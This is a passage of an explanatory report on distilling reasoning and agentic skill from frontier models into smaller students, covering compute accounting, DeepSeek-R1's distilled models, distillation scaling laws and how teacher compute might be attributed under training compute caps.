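# Distilling agentic skill from frontier models into models trained below compute caps

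## What distillation is and what a compute cap counts

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to make a small model that behaves like a large one but costs less to run. A training compute cap is a rule that forbids training a model with more than a set amount of computation. A student's training can stay well below a cap even if its teacher's training went far above it. How much this matters depends on what the student learns, especially how much agentic skill, which is the ability to complete a multi-step task by choosing actions, reading their results and correcting course.

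### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Pre-training sets most of these numbers. The model predicts the next token across a huge collection of text, and after each batch a program adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more probable. The result is a base model. Later training, often called post-training or fine-tuning, continues on smaller and more carefully chosen material. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the two stages use the same basic operations and differ only in amount, data and effect. Inference is the use of the finished model, during which the parameters stay fixed.

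When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a piece by the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. Training for step-by-step reasoning has since changed that balance. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-high scored 77% after additional training that Epoch AI guesses used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more inference compute on each question. Still, a small amount of the right training can apparently improve a model a great deal, and distillation is one way to provide such training.

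### Output probabilities and generated text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They started from the observation that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers carry information. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits may be almost certain that an image shows a 2, yet give 3 a thousand times the probability of 7. Those probabilities indicate that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, information that the label "2" alone leaves out.

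To bring these small probabilities into play, they raised what they called the temperature, T. A network first computes a raw score zᵢ for each possible answer i, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the teacher gives three answers scores of 10, 5 and 1, their probabilities at the normal temperature, T = 1, are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0001. A student trained on these learns little beyond which answer scored highest. At T = 5 the probabilities are 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. The student trains at the same raised temperature to match these "soft targets", then runs at T = 1 after training.

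Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test images from a standard collection of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 when trained only on the correct labels, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. Part of that gain may come from regularisation (anything that keeps a network from memorising its examples), because the small network trained alone had none. Regularisation does not as easily explain a further experiment, in which they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one number that made the student too unlikely to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

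A language model can serve as teacher in the same way, with a full set of probabilities at every token. The student's developer then needs access to those probabilities, and the two models must divide text into tokens in compatible ways. Distillation on generated text requires much less. The teacher answers a set of prompts, and the student trains to predict the answers token by token, as if a person had written them. The student sees only the tokens the teacher chose, so each token carries less information, but anyone who can query the teacher can collect the data. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an association of large AI companies, distinguishes distillation that a developer authorises from "adversarial" distillation, which can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

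Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for training on a teacher model's probabilities, and classes training on generated text as synthetic data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for both. The broader definition is more useful when considering a compute cap, because a student model can gain skill from either.

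### Reasoning traces and agent trajectories

Generated text may contain more than an answer. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. An agent is a model that can act through tools, and an agent trajectory is the full record of one run, made up of the agent's reasoning, its actions and whatever the environment returned. In the short invented trajectory below, the task is to find out why a shop's monthly sales report leaves out the last day of January.

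| Step | Reasoning | Action | What the environment returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reproduce the fault before changing anything | Run the two tests | January fails: the 31st is missing. April passes |
| 2 | The loop over days may stop too early | Open the report program | The loop starts at day 1 and stops before day 31 |
| 3 | Let the loop run through day 31 | Edit the line, run the tests | January passes. April fails: there is no 31 April |
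| 4 | The number 31 was the real mistake; months differ | Take the last day from the calendar, run the tests | Both tests pass |

The simplest way to learn from such records is behavior cloning, which is supervised training to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. In the formulation of Luo and colleagues, the student minimises

−Σₜ wₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the teacher's decision at step t, hₜ is everything that came before it, π is the probability the student assigns to that decision, and wₜ is an optional weight that lets a developer emphasize important steps. Training treats the table's third and fourth columns differently. The student learns to produce the reasoning and the actions. It reads the test results as context, but a mask excludes them from the score because an agent doesn't need to generate its environment's responses.

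Developers also choose which runs to train on. They commonly keep only successful runs, which for software they can identify with tests. Luo and colleagues warn that a corpus of clean successes may contain no examples of recovery. A filter that rejected any run with a failed edit would discard the run above, in which the agent notices a bad repair and corrects it from step 3 to step 4. Even a good corpus records only situations the teacher encountered, so a student that makes an early mistake of its own can end up in a situation no demonstration covers. On-policy distillation is meant to address this problem by having the student make its own attempts, which the teacher scores or corrects.

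### Two formulas for compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters spends about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, shows why this pass costs twice as much as the forward one: the computer needs gradients for the weights and for the inputs too. The sum is 2N + 4N = 6N. With D for the number of training tokens:

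training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

Both approximations come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N is the number of active parameters. The formulas leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. As a fraction of the rest of the compute, attention is roughly the text's length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts were 1,024 tokens long. For a trajectory of 20,000 tokens and a width of 7,000, it would add about 24%, which is too little to affect comparisons between quantities that differ a hundredfold.

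### What a cap forbids and what a threshold triggers

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international regime under which states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centers, and verify one another's compliance. Barnett calls the limit a threshold, but it is a cap in the full sense because it prohibits larger training runs.

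A training compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer may still train a model but takes on duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, lists no existing regime that imposes obligations on inference.

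Caps and thresholds both use compute as a proxy for capability, which nobody can measure before a model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a computing provider can check it without seeing the model's design, and a high threshold singles out developers who can afford to comply. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls in proportion to C^−0.050 when the developer allocates the compute C optimally, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89.

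Lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that every link from compute to risk is imperfect. They would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, concluding that compute should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a cap uses it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because of data that other models generate, though they still consider compute the best proxy available before deployment.

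Compute is a crude measure, but the argument for capping it is that inspectors can control training more easily than what happens to a model afterwards. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, and that no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A model too dangerous to exist should therefore be stopped at the training run. Barnett says this reasoning holds only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models trainable below the limit remain harmless. Distillation bears directly on the second condition, but his list of developments that could undermine the regime doesn't include it.

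### An invented student

Suppose, in round numbers, that a developer has used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher with 100 billion active parameters. The student has 30 billion parameters, and its developer pre-trained it on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The teacher then produces 1 million trajectories of 20,000 tokens each, or 20 billion tokens in total. The student's developer keeps the best 100,000 trajectories, which contain 2 billion tokens, and trains the student on them once.

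| Computation | Arithmetic | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | assumed | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Pre-training the student | 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the trajectories | 2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Training the student on the best tenth | 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

Training the student on the trajectories takes 1/7,500 of the compute used to pre-train it. Generation compute, the inference the teacher runs to produce the data, is eleven times larger, mainly because the developer discards nine runs in ten, but it still equals only 0.15% of the student's pre-training compute. These figures rest on a simplified teacher. By the training formula, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have to train on about 330 trillion tokens to use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a real teacher trained with that much compute would probably be larger.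 With five times the active parameters, generation would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, still under 1% of the student's pre-training compute. Generation can take a larger share when a developer uses synthetic text for pre-training itself. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case, it came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP. The student's own training used 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the limit, and adding the generation compute changes the total only in the third decimal. Adding the teacher's training compute raises the total to 2.03 × 10²⁶, twenty times the limit. Counting some or all of a teacher's training compute toward the student's total is called attribution, and in this example only attribution can put the student over the cap.

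Pistillo and Villalobos propose two forms of it for thresholds. One would regulate a student whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, regardless of the student's own total. The other would allow for a saving of up to about ten times when counting the student's compute. If that means multiplying the student's total by ten, the invented student would count as 2.7 × 10²⁵, over the cap but far below its teacher. The factor of ten is uncertain because it rests on comparisons of model size as well as compute, and they acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings. The distilled language models among their examples, such as DistilBERT and Orca, classify text or answer questions, so they are weak evidence about a student that has to repair software over dozens of steps.

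The teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn, which is a reason to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. But one teacher can supply thousands of students, and a rule that added the full 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to each student's total would count the same operations thousands of times. It would also add as much for a student that learned almost nothing as for one that learned nearly everything. A sensible rule therefore depends on how much of the teacher's agentic skill the student gains from 100,000 trajectories and 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Whose compute a regulator should count toward the student is a separate question of policy.

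## DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and six smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built them. That September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a supplement that itemises the training data and the cost. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper, said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so others could check and improve the method (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*).

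The most successful of R1's distilled models started from a base that had probably used about as much pre-training compute as R1's own base. The common account of R1, in which a huge model's skill is distilled into small models trained with little compute, fits the compute figures only for the smaller students.

### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It first trained the model without worked examples, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at a task more probable. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, including the working. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by comparing the final result with a known answer or running the code against tests. Answers that put the working and the result in their proper places earned a further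 reward.

Training then compared each answer with the other 15. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the format reward, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

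V3-Base started at 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with numerical answers, and reached 77.9% after 10,400 training steps. It wrote longer working and went back to earlier steps, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. But the resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its working and did poorly at ordinary writing.

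To fix this, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, trained it on a few thousand R1-Zero solutions that annotators and another model had rewritten for readability, and then applied reinforcement learning. It next collected about 800,000 samples, mostly from the resulting model, and fine-tuned the original V3-Base on them. A last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, produced R1.

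### The 800,000 samples

DeepSeek trained the six students on the same 800,000 samples. It describes the samples as R1's, but the reasoning traces came from an unfinished version of R1, taken after the first round of reinforcement learning.

For each reasoning prompt, DeepSeek sampled several answers and kept only the correct ones. When simple rules could not determine whether an answer was correct, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, judged it against a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The final set contains 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. It consists of 395,285 mathematics samples averaging about 6,100 tokens, 211,129 coding samples averaging about 7,400, about 20,500 samples on science and logic, and 177,812 on general tasks such as writing and factual questions.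 Creating the set took 5,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $10,000.

Nearly every sample is a single question and a single answer. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, so its traces never show a model reacting to tool results, which makes them poor material for teaching agentic skill. R1 itself had gained little agentic skill over V3. It scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, against V3's 42.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the small difference to the limited reinforcement learning they had done on software engineering. The published comparison of the six distilled models includes no test of this kind, so the evidence that follows is about reasoning.

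### What the students gained

Four of the students started from Qwen models made by Alibaba, and two from Llama models made by Meta. DeepSeek fine-tuned each on the full set for two to three passes. It expected reinforcement learning to improve them further but left it out to show what distillation achieves alone.

The table combines the students' scores from the *Nature* version with R1's at different stages. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's. LiveCodeBench takes its tasks from programming contests, and Codeforces is a contest site that rates its participants. All percentages are for a single attempt.

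| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 32.9% | 759 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% | 1691 |
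| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 57.5% | 1633 |
| Unfinished R1, source of the traces | 74.0% | 95.9% | 63.5% | 1687 |
| V3-Base fine-tuned on the same samples | 78.1% | 95.4% | 64.6% | 1746 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 65.9% | 2029 |

DeepSeek compared the students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not with the Qwen and Llama models they started from. The best before-and-after comparison is therefore V3-Base. With V3's ordinary post-training, it scored 39.2% on AIME, 36.2% on LiveCodeBench and 1134 on Codeforces. Fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples, it scored 78.1%, 64.6% and 1746. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the closest comparison to its starting point is Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which scored 7.9% on AIME to the student's 55.5%. That model is from an older generation of Qwen than the student's base, so the comparison gives only the rough size of the gain.

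The 32-billion-parameter student came within 1.4 points of its teacher on AIME, which is less than half a problem out of the 30 set each year. It trailed by 6 points on LiveCodeBench and by almost 9 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 70.7%). A student may pick up a way of working more easily than the knowledge that hard science questions require.

These scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what small models can do now. The test problems may also have leaked into some model's training data. To check for this, DeepSeek tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after R1 was trained, and R1 solved 75%. DeepSeek reported no such check for the distilled models. The scores are still useful for comparing models trained on identical samples, since a leak in those samples would have helped all of them.

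### Distillation against reinforcement learning on one base

A developer without a teacher model could apply reinforcement learning directly to a small model. DeepSeek tried this on Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32-billion-parameter student, training it for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science questions.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
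|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Even when the directly trained model made 64 attempts at each AIME problem and gave its most common answer, it scored 60.0%, still well below the distilled model's score with one attempt.

Reinforcement learning was less effective on smaller models. In early trials on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, it brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%. DeepSeek chose that model because it was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data could not have included traces from such models.

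Guo and colleagues conclude that distilling a stronger model into a small one works very well, while direct reinforcement learning on the small model takes enormous compute and may still fall short. Their reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B involved at least 10,000 steps of 512 answers, or about 5 million answers. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumption), generating them and training on them would have taken roughly 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about three or four times the compute for distilling R1 into the same base model. Either amount is less than a thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap. The difference in performance is more important, as the distilled model scored 25 points higher.

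The comparison is not entirely even. DeepSeek limited the 32-billion-parameter model's answers to about 33,000 tokens throughout, whereas it doubled that limit late in R1-Zero's training and saw the score jump when it did. R1 also started from readable examples, which the 32-billion model lacked. A better recipe might have narrowed the gap, so the experiment doesn't show the most that reinforcement learning can achieve at this size. Guo and colleagues add that going beyond the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. On that view, distillation takes little compute to spread a skill, but some developer must first use the compute to produce it.

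### The compute behind teacher and students

DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose; the accusation that it copied American models deliberately is a separate matter. By the usual formula, the teacher's pre-training took

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

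Turning V3-Base into R1, including training R1-Zero and creating the sample set, took 147,000 GPU-hours, which cost $294,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million. If a dollar bought about the same compute in both stages, the later training added about a twentieth of the base model's compute, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text, which uses chips less efficiently.

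The estimates below for the student models assume 18 trillion pre-training tokens for the Qwen bases and 15 trillion for the Llama bases, the round figures Alibaba and Meta have given. The estimates exclude the additional mathematics training behind the two smallest Qwen bases. The last column assumes three passes over the samples.

| Student | Pre-training its base (FLOP) | As a share of the teacher's pre-training | Fine-tuning on the samples (FLOP) |
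|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5% | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 23% | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Llama, 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 22% | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 46% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 105% | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Llama, 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 192% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |

The fine-tuning was as cheap as commonly reported. For the 32-billion-parameter student, it took about 1/1,400 of the compute used to train its base model, and would have cost a few thousand dollars at DeepSeek's prices. But pre-training a model of that size on about 17 trillion tokens takes as much compute as pre-training the teacher did. Even if Alibaba had used only half the assumed number of tokens for the base model, its pre-training would have taken about half as much compute as the teacher's. The amounts are this close because the teacher, despite having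 671 billion parameters, uses only slightly more parameters per token than the student does.

### Which stage's skill the students copied

The 32-billion-parameter student's base model had already had a pre-training run about as large as the teacher's, so distillation did not give the student the benefits of a much larger run. The student lacked the product of the teacher's reinforcement learning, which accounts for about a twentieth of the teacher's compute. The 800,000 samples supplied this as worked solutions.

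The teacher's base model still mattered. Nearly the same reinforcement learning took V3-Base to 77.9% on AIME and Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0%, although the two had used similar amounts of pre-training compute. V3-Base's larger total number of parameters, its training text or its longer answers may explain the difference. In training, V3-Base found solutions that the smaller model did not find on its own but could learn to produce from examples. This does not show whether the traces gave the student a new ability or made it use one it already had. Experiments with only about a thousand traces test that more directly.

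The smaller students are better evidence of skill passing below a cap. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would prohibit the teacher and the bases of the 14-, 32- and 70-billion-parameter students. It would allow the 7-billion-parameter student, which solved 55.5% of the AIME problems, about three quarters of its teacher's score, with less than a quarter of the teacher's pre-training compute. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow all seven models. The 32-billion-parameter student would stay under that cap even if all the teacher's compute were added to its own, for a total of about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

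The compute attributed to a student would also depend on who distilled it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that developers count the training of a teacher but leave out open resources they obtain free from others. They object that DeepSeek's reported cost for V3, under $6 million, omitted R1, which had served as a teacher in V3's later training. Under their rules, DeepSeek would have to count R1's 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP toward the 32-billion student, but not the similar amount Alibaba spent on the student's base model, which was free to download. Because R1's weights are also public, an unconnected developer who downloaded both models and repeated the distillation would count only the samples and the fine-tuning, perhaps 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a total about 400 times smaller for the same student. Casper and colleagues defend the exemption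 because the origins of open models are often impossible to trace and anyone can use them. They add that regulators may want a special rule for open models that had already passed a threshold, and R1 would have passed one set at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Small students and long traces

The 1.5-billion-parameter student did much worse than the others. It beat GPT-4o in mathematics despite its small size, but its base model had specialised in mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, it scored about half as high as GPT-4o.

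Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) report in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models of 3 billion parameters or fewer do not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or from larger teachers. Their method, Mix Distillation, trains a small student on a mix of long and short traces, or on a mix of traces from a larger and a smaller teacher. This worked significantly better than training on either kind of data alone. DeepSeek used the same samples for all six students, so its 1.5-billion-parameter model may have learned less than it could have from a more suitable set.

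Later work is consistent with this. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarises studies in which small students deteriorated sharply after training on even a small amount of long-trace data, and others in which the strongest teacher did not always produce the best student. Some researchers have built a range of teachers between a model that reasons at length and one that answers directly. Students typically did best with a teacher from the middle of that range.

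The difficulty would matter under a compute cap only if the cap were very low. Pre-training a 3-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a thirtieth of a 10²⁵ FLOP cap, and a developer limited to 3 × 10²³ FLOP could still train a larger model on less text. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student learned a great deal from traces averaging thousands of tokens. Measuring the capacity gap, which is how much larger a teacher can be than its student before the student starts to learn less, takes many teachers and students of different sizes.

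## Apple's scaling law for distillation

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models at Apple to measure how much a student gains from a better teacher. They used the results to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a new student's loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the quality of its teacher. They also worked out when distillation takes less compute than ordinary training, which depends on whether one counts the teacher's own compute.

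### What the experiments varied

The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web pages. The teacher supplied its full probabilities for every token during the student's pre-training, so the method is closer to that of Hinton and colleagues than to DeepSeek's fine-tuning on written traces. A temperature of 1 worked best, whereas Hinton and colleagues had used higher temperatures. Busbridge and colleagues suggest this is because most sentences can continue in many ways, so a language model's unaltered probabilities already carry information about the alternatives.

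Apple's researchers measured loss as cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.25 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10.5%, and a loss of 2.00 corresponds to about 13.5%.

One set of experiments distilled six teachers, ranging from 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, into students of many sizes. Another kept the students the same and varied both the size of the teachers and the number of tokens they were trained on. A large teacher trained briefly and a small one trained for longer produced equally good students if they had the same loss, so the law can describe a teacher by its loss alone.

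### The fitted law

For ordinary training, a model with N parameters and D training tokens reaches a loss of

L(N, D) = 1.22 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

The 1.22 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. For a student with N_S parameters, trained on D_S tokens by a teacher with loss L_T, the law is

L_S = L_T + m × (2243/N_S^0.321 + 24181/D_S^0.637)^0.764

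m = L_T^(−2.549) × [1 + (L_T / (1.315 × L̃_S))^11.1]^(−47)

Here L̃_S is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap. The gap shrinks as the student gets more parameters and more text. But the multiplier m grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Busbridge and colleagues fitted the law to 697 distillation runs, and its predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, even for students stronger than those used in the fit.

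### When a better teacher makes a worse student

The student gets worse if the gap widens faster than the teacher improves, which is how the law accounts for the capacity gap. The table gives the law's predictions for a student with 198 million parameters trained on 512 billion tokens. Each teacher was trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
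|---|---|---|
| 546 million | 2.51 | 2.53 |
| 975 million | 2.38 | 2.45 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.42 |
| 4.82 billion | 2.08 | 2.43 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| None (ordinary training) | – | 2.44 |

Between the 1.82-billion and 7.75-billion teachers, the teacher's loss falls by 0.25 but the gap grows by 0.27. The net harm is only about 1%, no larger than the law's error, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't prove it. Busbridge and colleagues did observe the same reversal in their measured runs.

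They use a simplified mathematical model to explain why a better teacher can produce a worse student. The thing to be learned has many independent components. Suppose each should have strength 1, and no model's total strength, the square root of the sum of squares, may exceed 3. A teacher with nine components can give each its full strength. A teacher with 36 gets closer to the truth overall but has to halve the strength of each. A student with room for only nine components then copies nine of them at half strength, and ends up worse than it would have with the smaller teacher. In a test on small artificial networks, a student also got worse when a teacher of fixed size trained on more data, so the effect doesn't depend on the teacher's size alone.

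In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues also describe a best teacher size for each student. Busbridge and colleagues treat such a rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has the best mix of size and training data for its compute.

A later paper, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026), complicates the idea that only a teacher's loss matters. Lu and Liu pre-trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, which spanned four sizes and six amounts of training. The student learned from a mix of the teacher's probabilities and the actual next tokens, and they chose the best mix for each teacher. Gains are relative to the same student trained without a teacher. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

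| Teacher's parameters and training tokens | Teacher's training compute ÷ student's | Gain in accuracy, 15 benchmarks | Perplexity improvement, 11 other text collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion, 30 billion | 0.25 | 1.3% | −0.5% |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | 1 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 8 billion, 30 billion | 2.8 | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | 6 | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | 28 | 2.8% | 7.2% |

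Even a teacher smaller and less trained than the student raised the student's benchmark accuracy slightly. Giving the 8-billion-parameter teacher ten times more training reduced the gain from 4.3% to 2.8%. These gains are relative to the student's average accuracy of 40.1% without a teacher, so the drop is about 0.6 percentage points, and Lu and Liu note that the benchmark results are noisy. The perplexity results are smoother, and they also show the same teacher's benefit falling, from a peak of 8.9% after 100 billion tokens to 7.2%.

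The third and fourth teachers in the table had almost the same loss on the kind of text they were trained on, and they improved the student's predictions of that text by 3.2% and 3.3%. On other text, the smaller teacher, which was trained on ten times as much text, improved the student more. Teacher loss therefore predicted the student's loss on text like the training data, as Apple found, but was less useful for predicting how well the student generalised.

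The reversal also appears in mathematics scores. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) had students write their own solutions while a teacher scored each token. A student with 0.5 billion parameters reached 40.8% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. But students with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better with each larger teacher. These are single runs, but they suggest that the capacity gap mostly affects students far smaller than a compute cap would require.

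### Switches for the teacher's compute

To compare distillation with ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues count compute as

FLOP ≈ 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T) × (δ_inference × D_S + δ_pretraining × 3D_T)

F(N) is the inference compute per token, roughly 2N. The first term is the compute for training the student. The terms in brackets cover the teacher's inference on the student's D_S tokens and the teacher's pre-training on D_T tokens. Each δ is 1 if its term is counted and 0 if it is not.

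The hypothetical 30-billion-parameter student shows how much the switches matter. This time, its 100-billion-parameter teacher supplies probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens of the student's pre-training.

| Situation | δ_inference | δ_pretraining | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher exists and its probabilities are already stored | 0 | 0 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| The teacher exists but still has to process the text | 1 | 0 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
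| The developer must train a teacher, which will serve many students | 0 | 1 | 2.03 × 10²⁶ |
| The developer must train a teacher for this student alone | 1 | 1 | 2.06 × 10²⁶ |

The teacher's inference now takes more compute than the student's training, whereas generating the trajectories took only a tiny fraction of the student's training compute. As before, the student exceeds a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP only if the teacher's pre-training counts toward it.

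Leaving out the teacher's inference compute makes sense when the teacher has many students, because the developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them. Storing all of them for 2 trillion tokens would take about 260 petabytes. Busbridge and colleagues found that storing probabilities for only the 128 most probable tokens at each position, and mixing in some ordinary training, worked almost as well.

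Their formula also allows values of δ between 0 and 1, though they use only the two extremes. A regulator could use a fraction to divide a teacher's compute among its students. If 28 students shared the teacher's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally, each would count as about 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the cap. A developer could therefore bring a student under the cap by training more students.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

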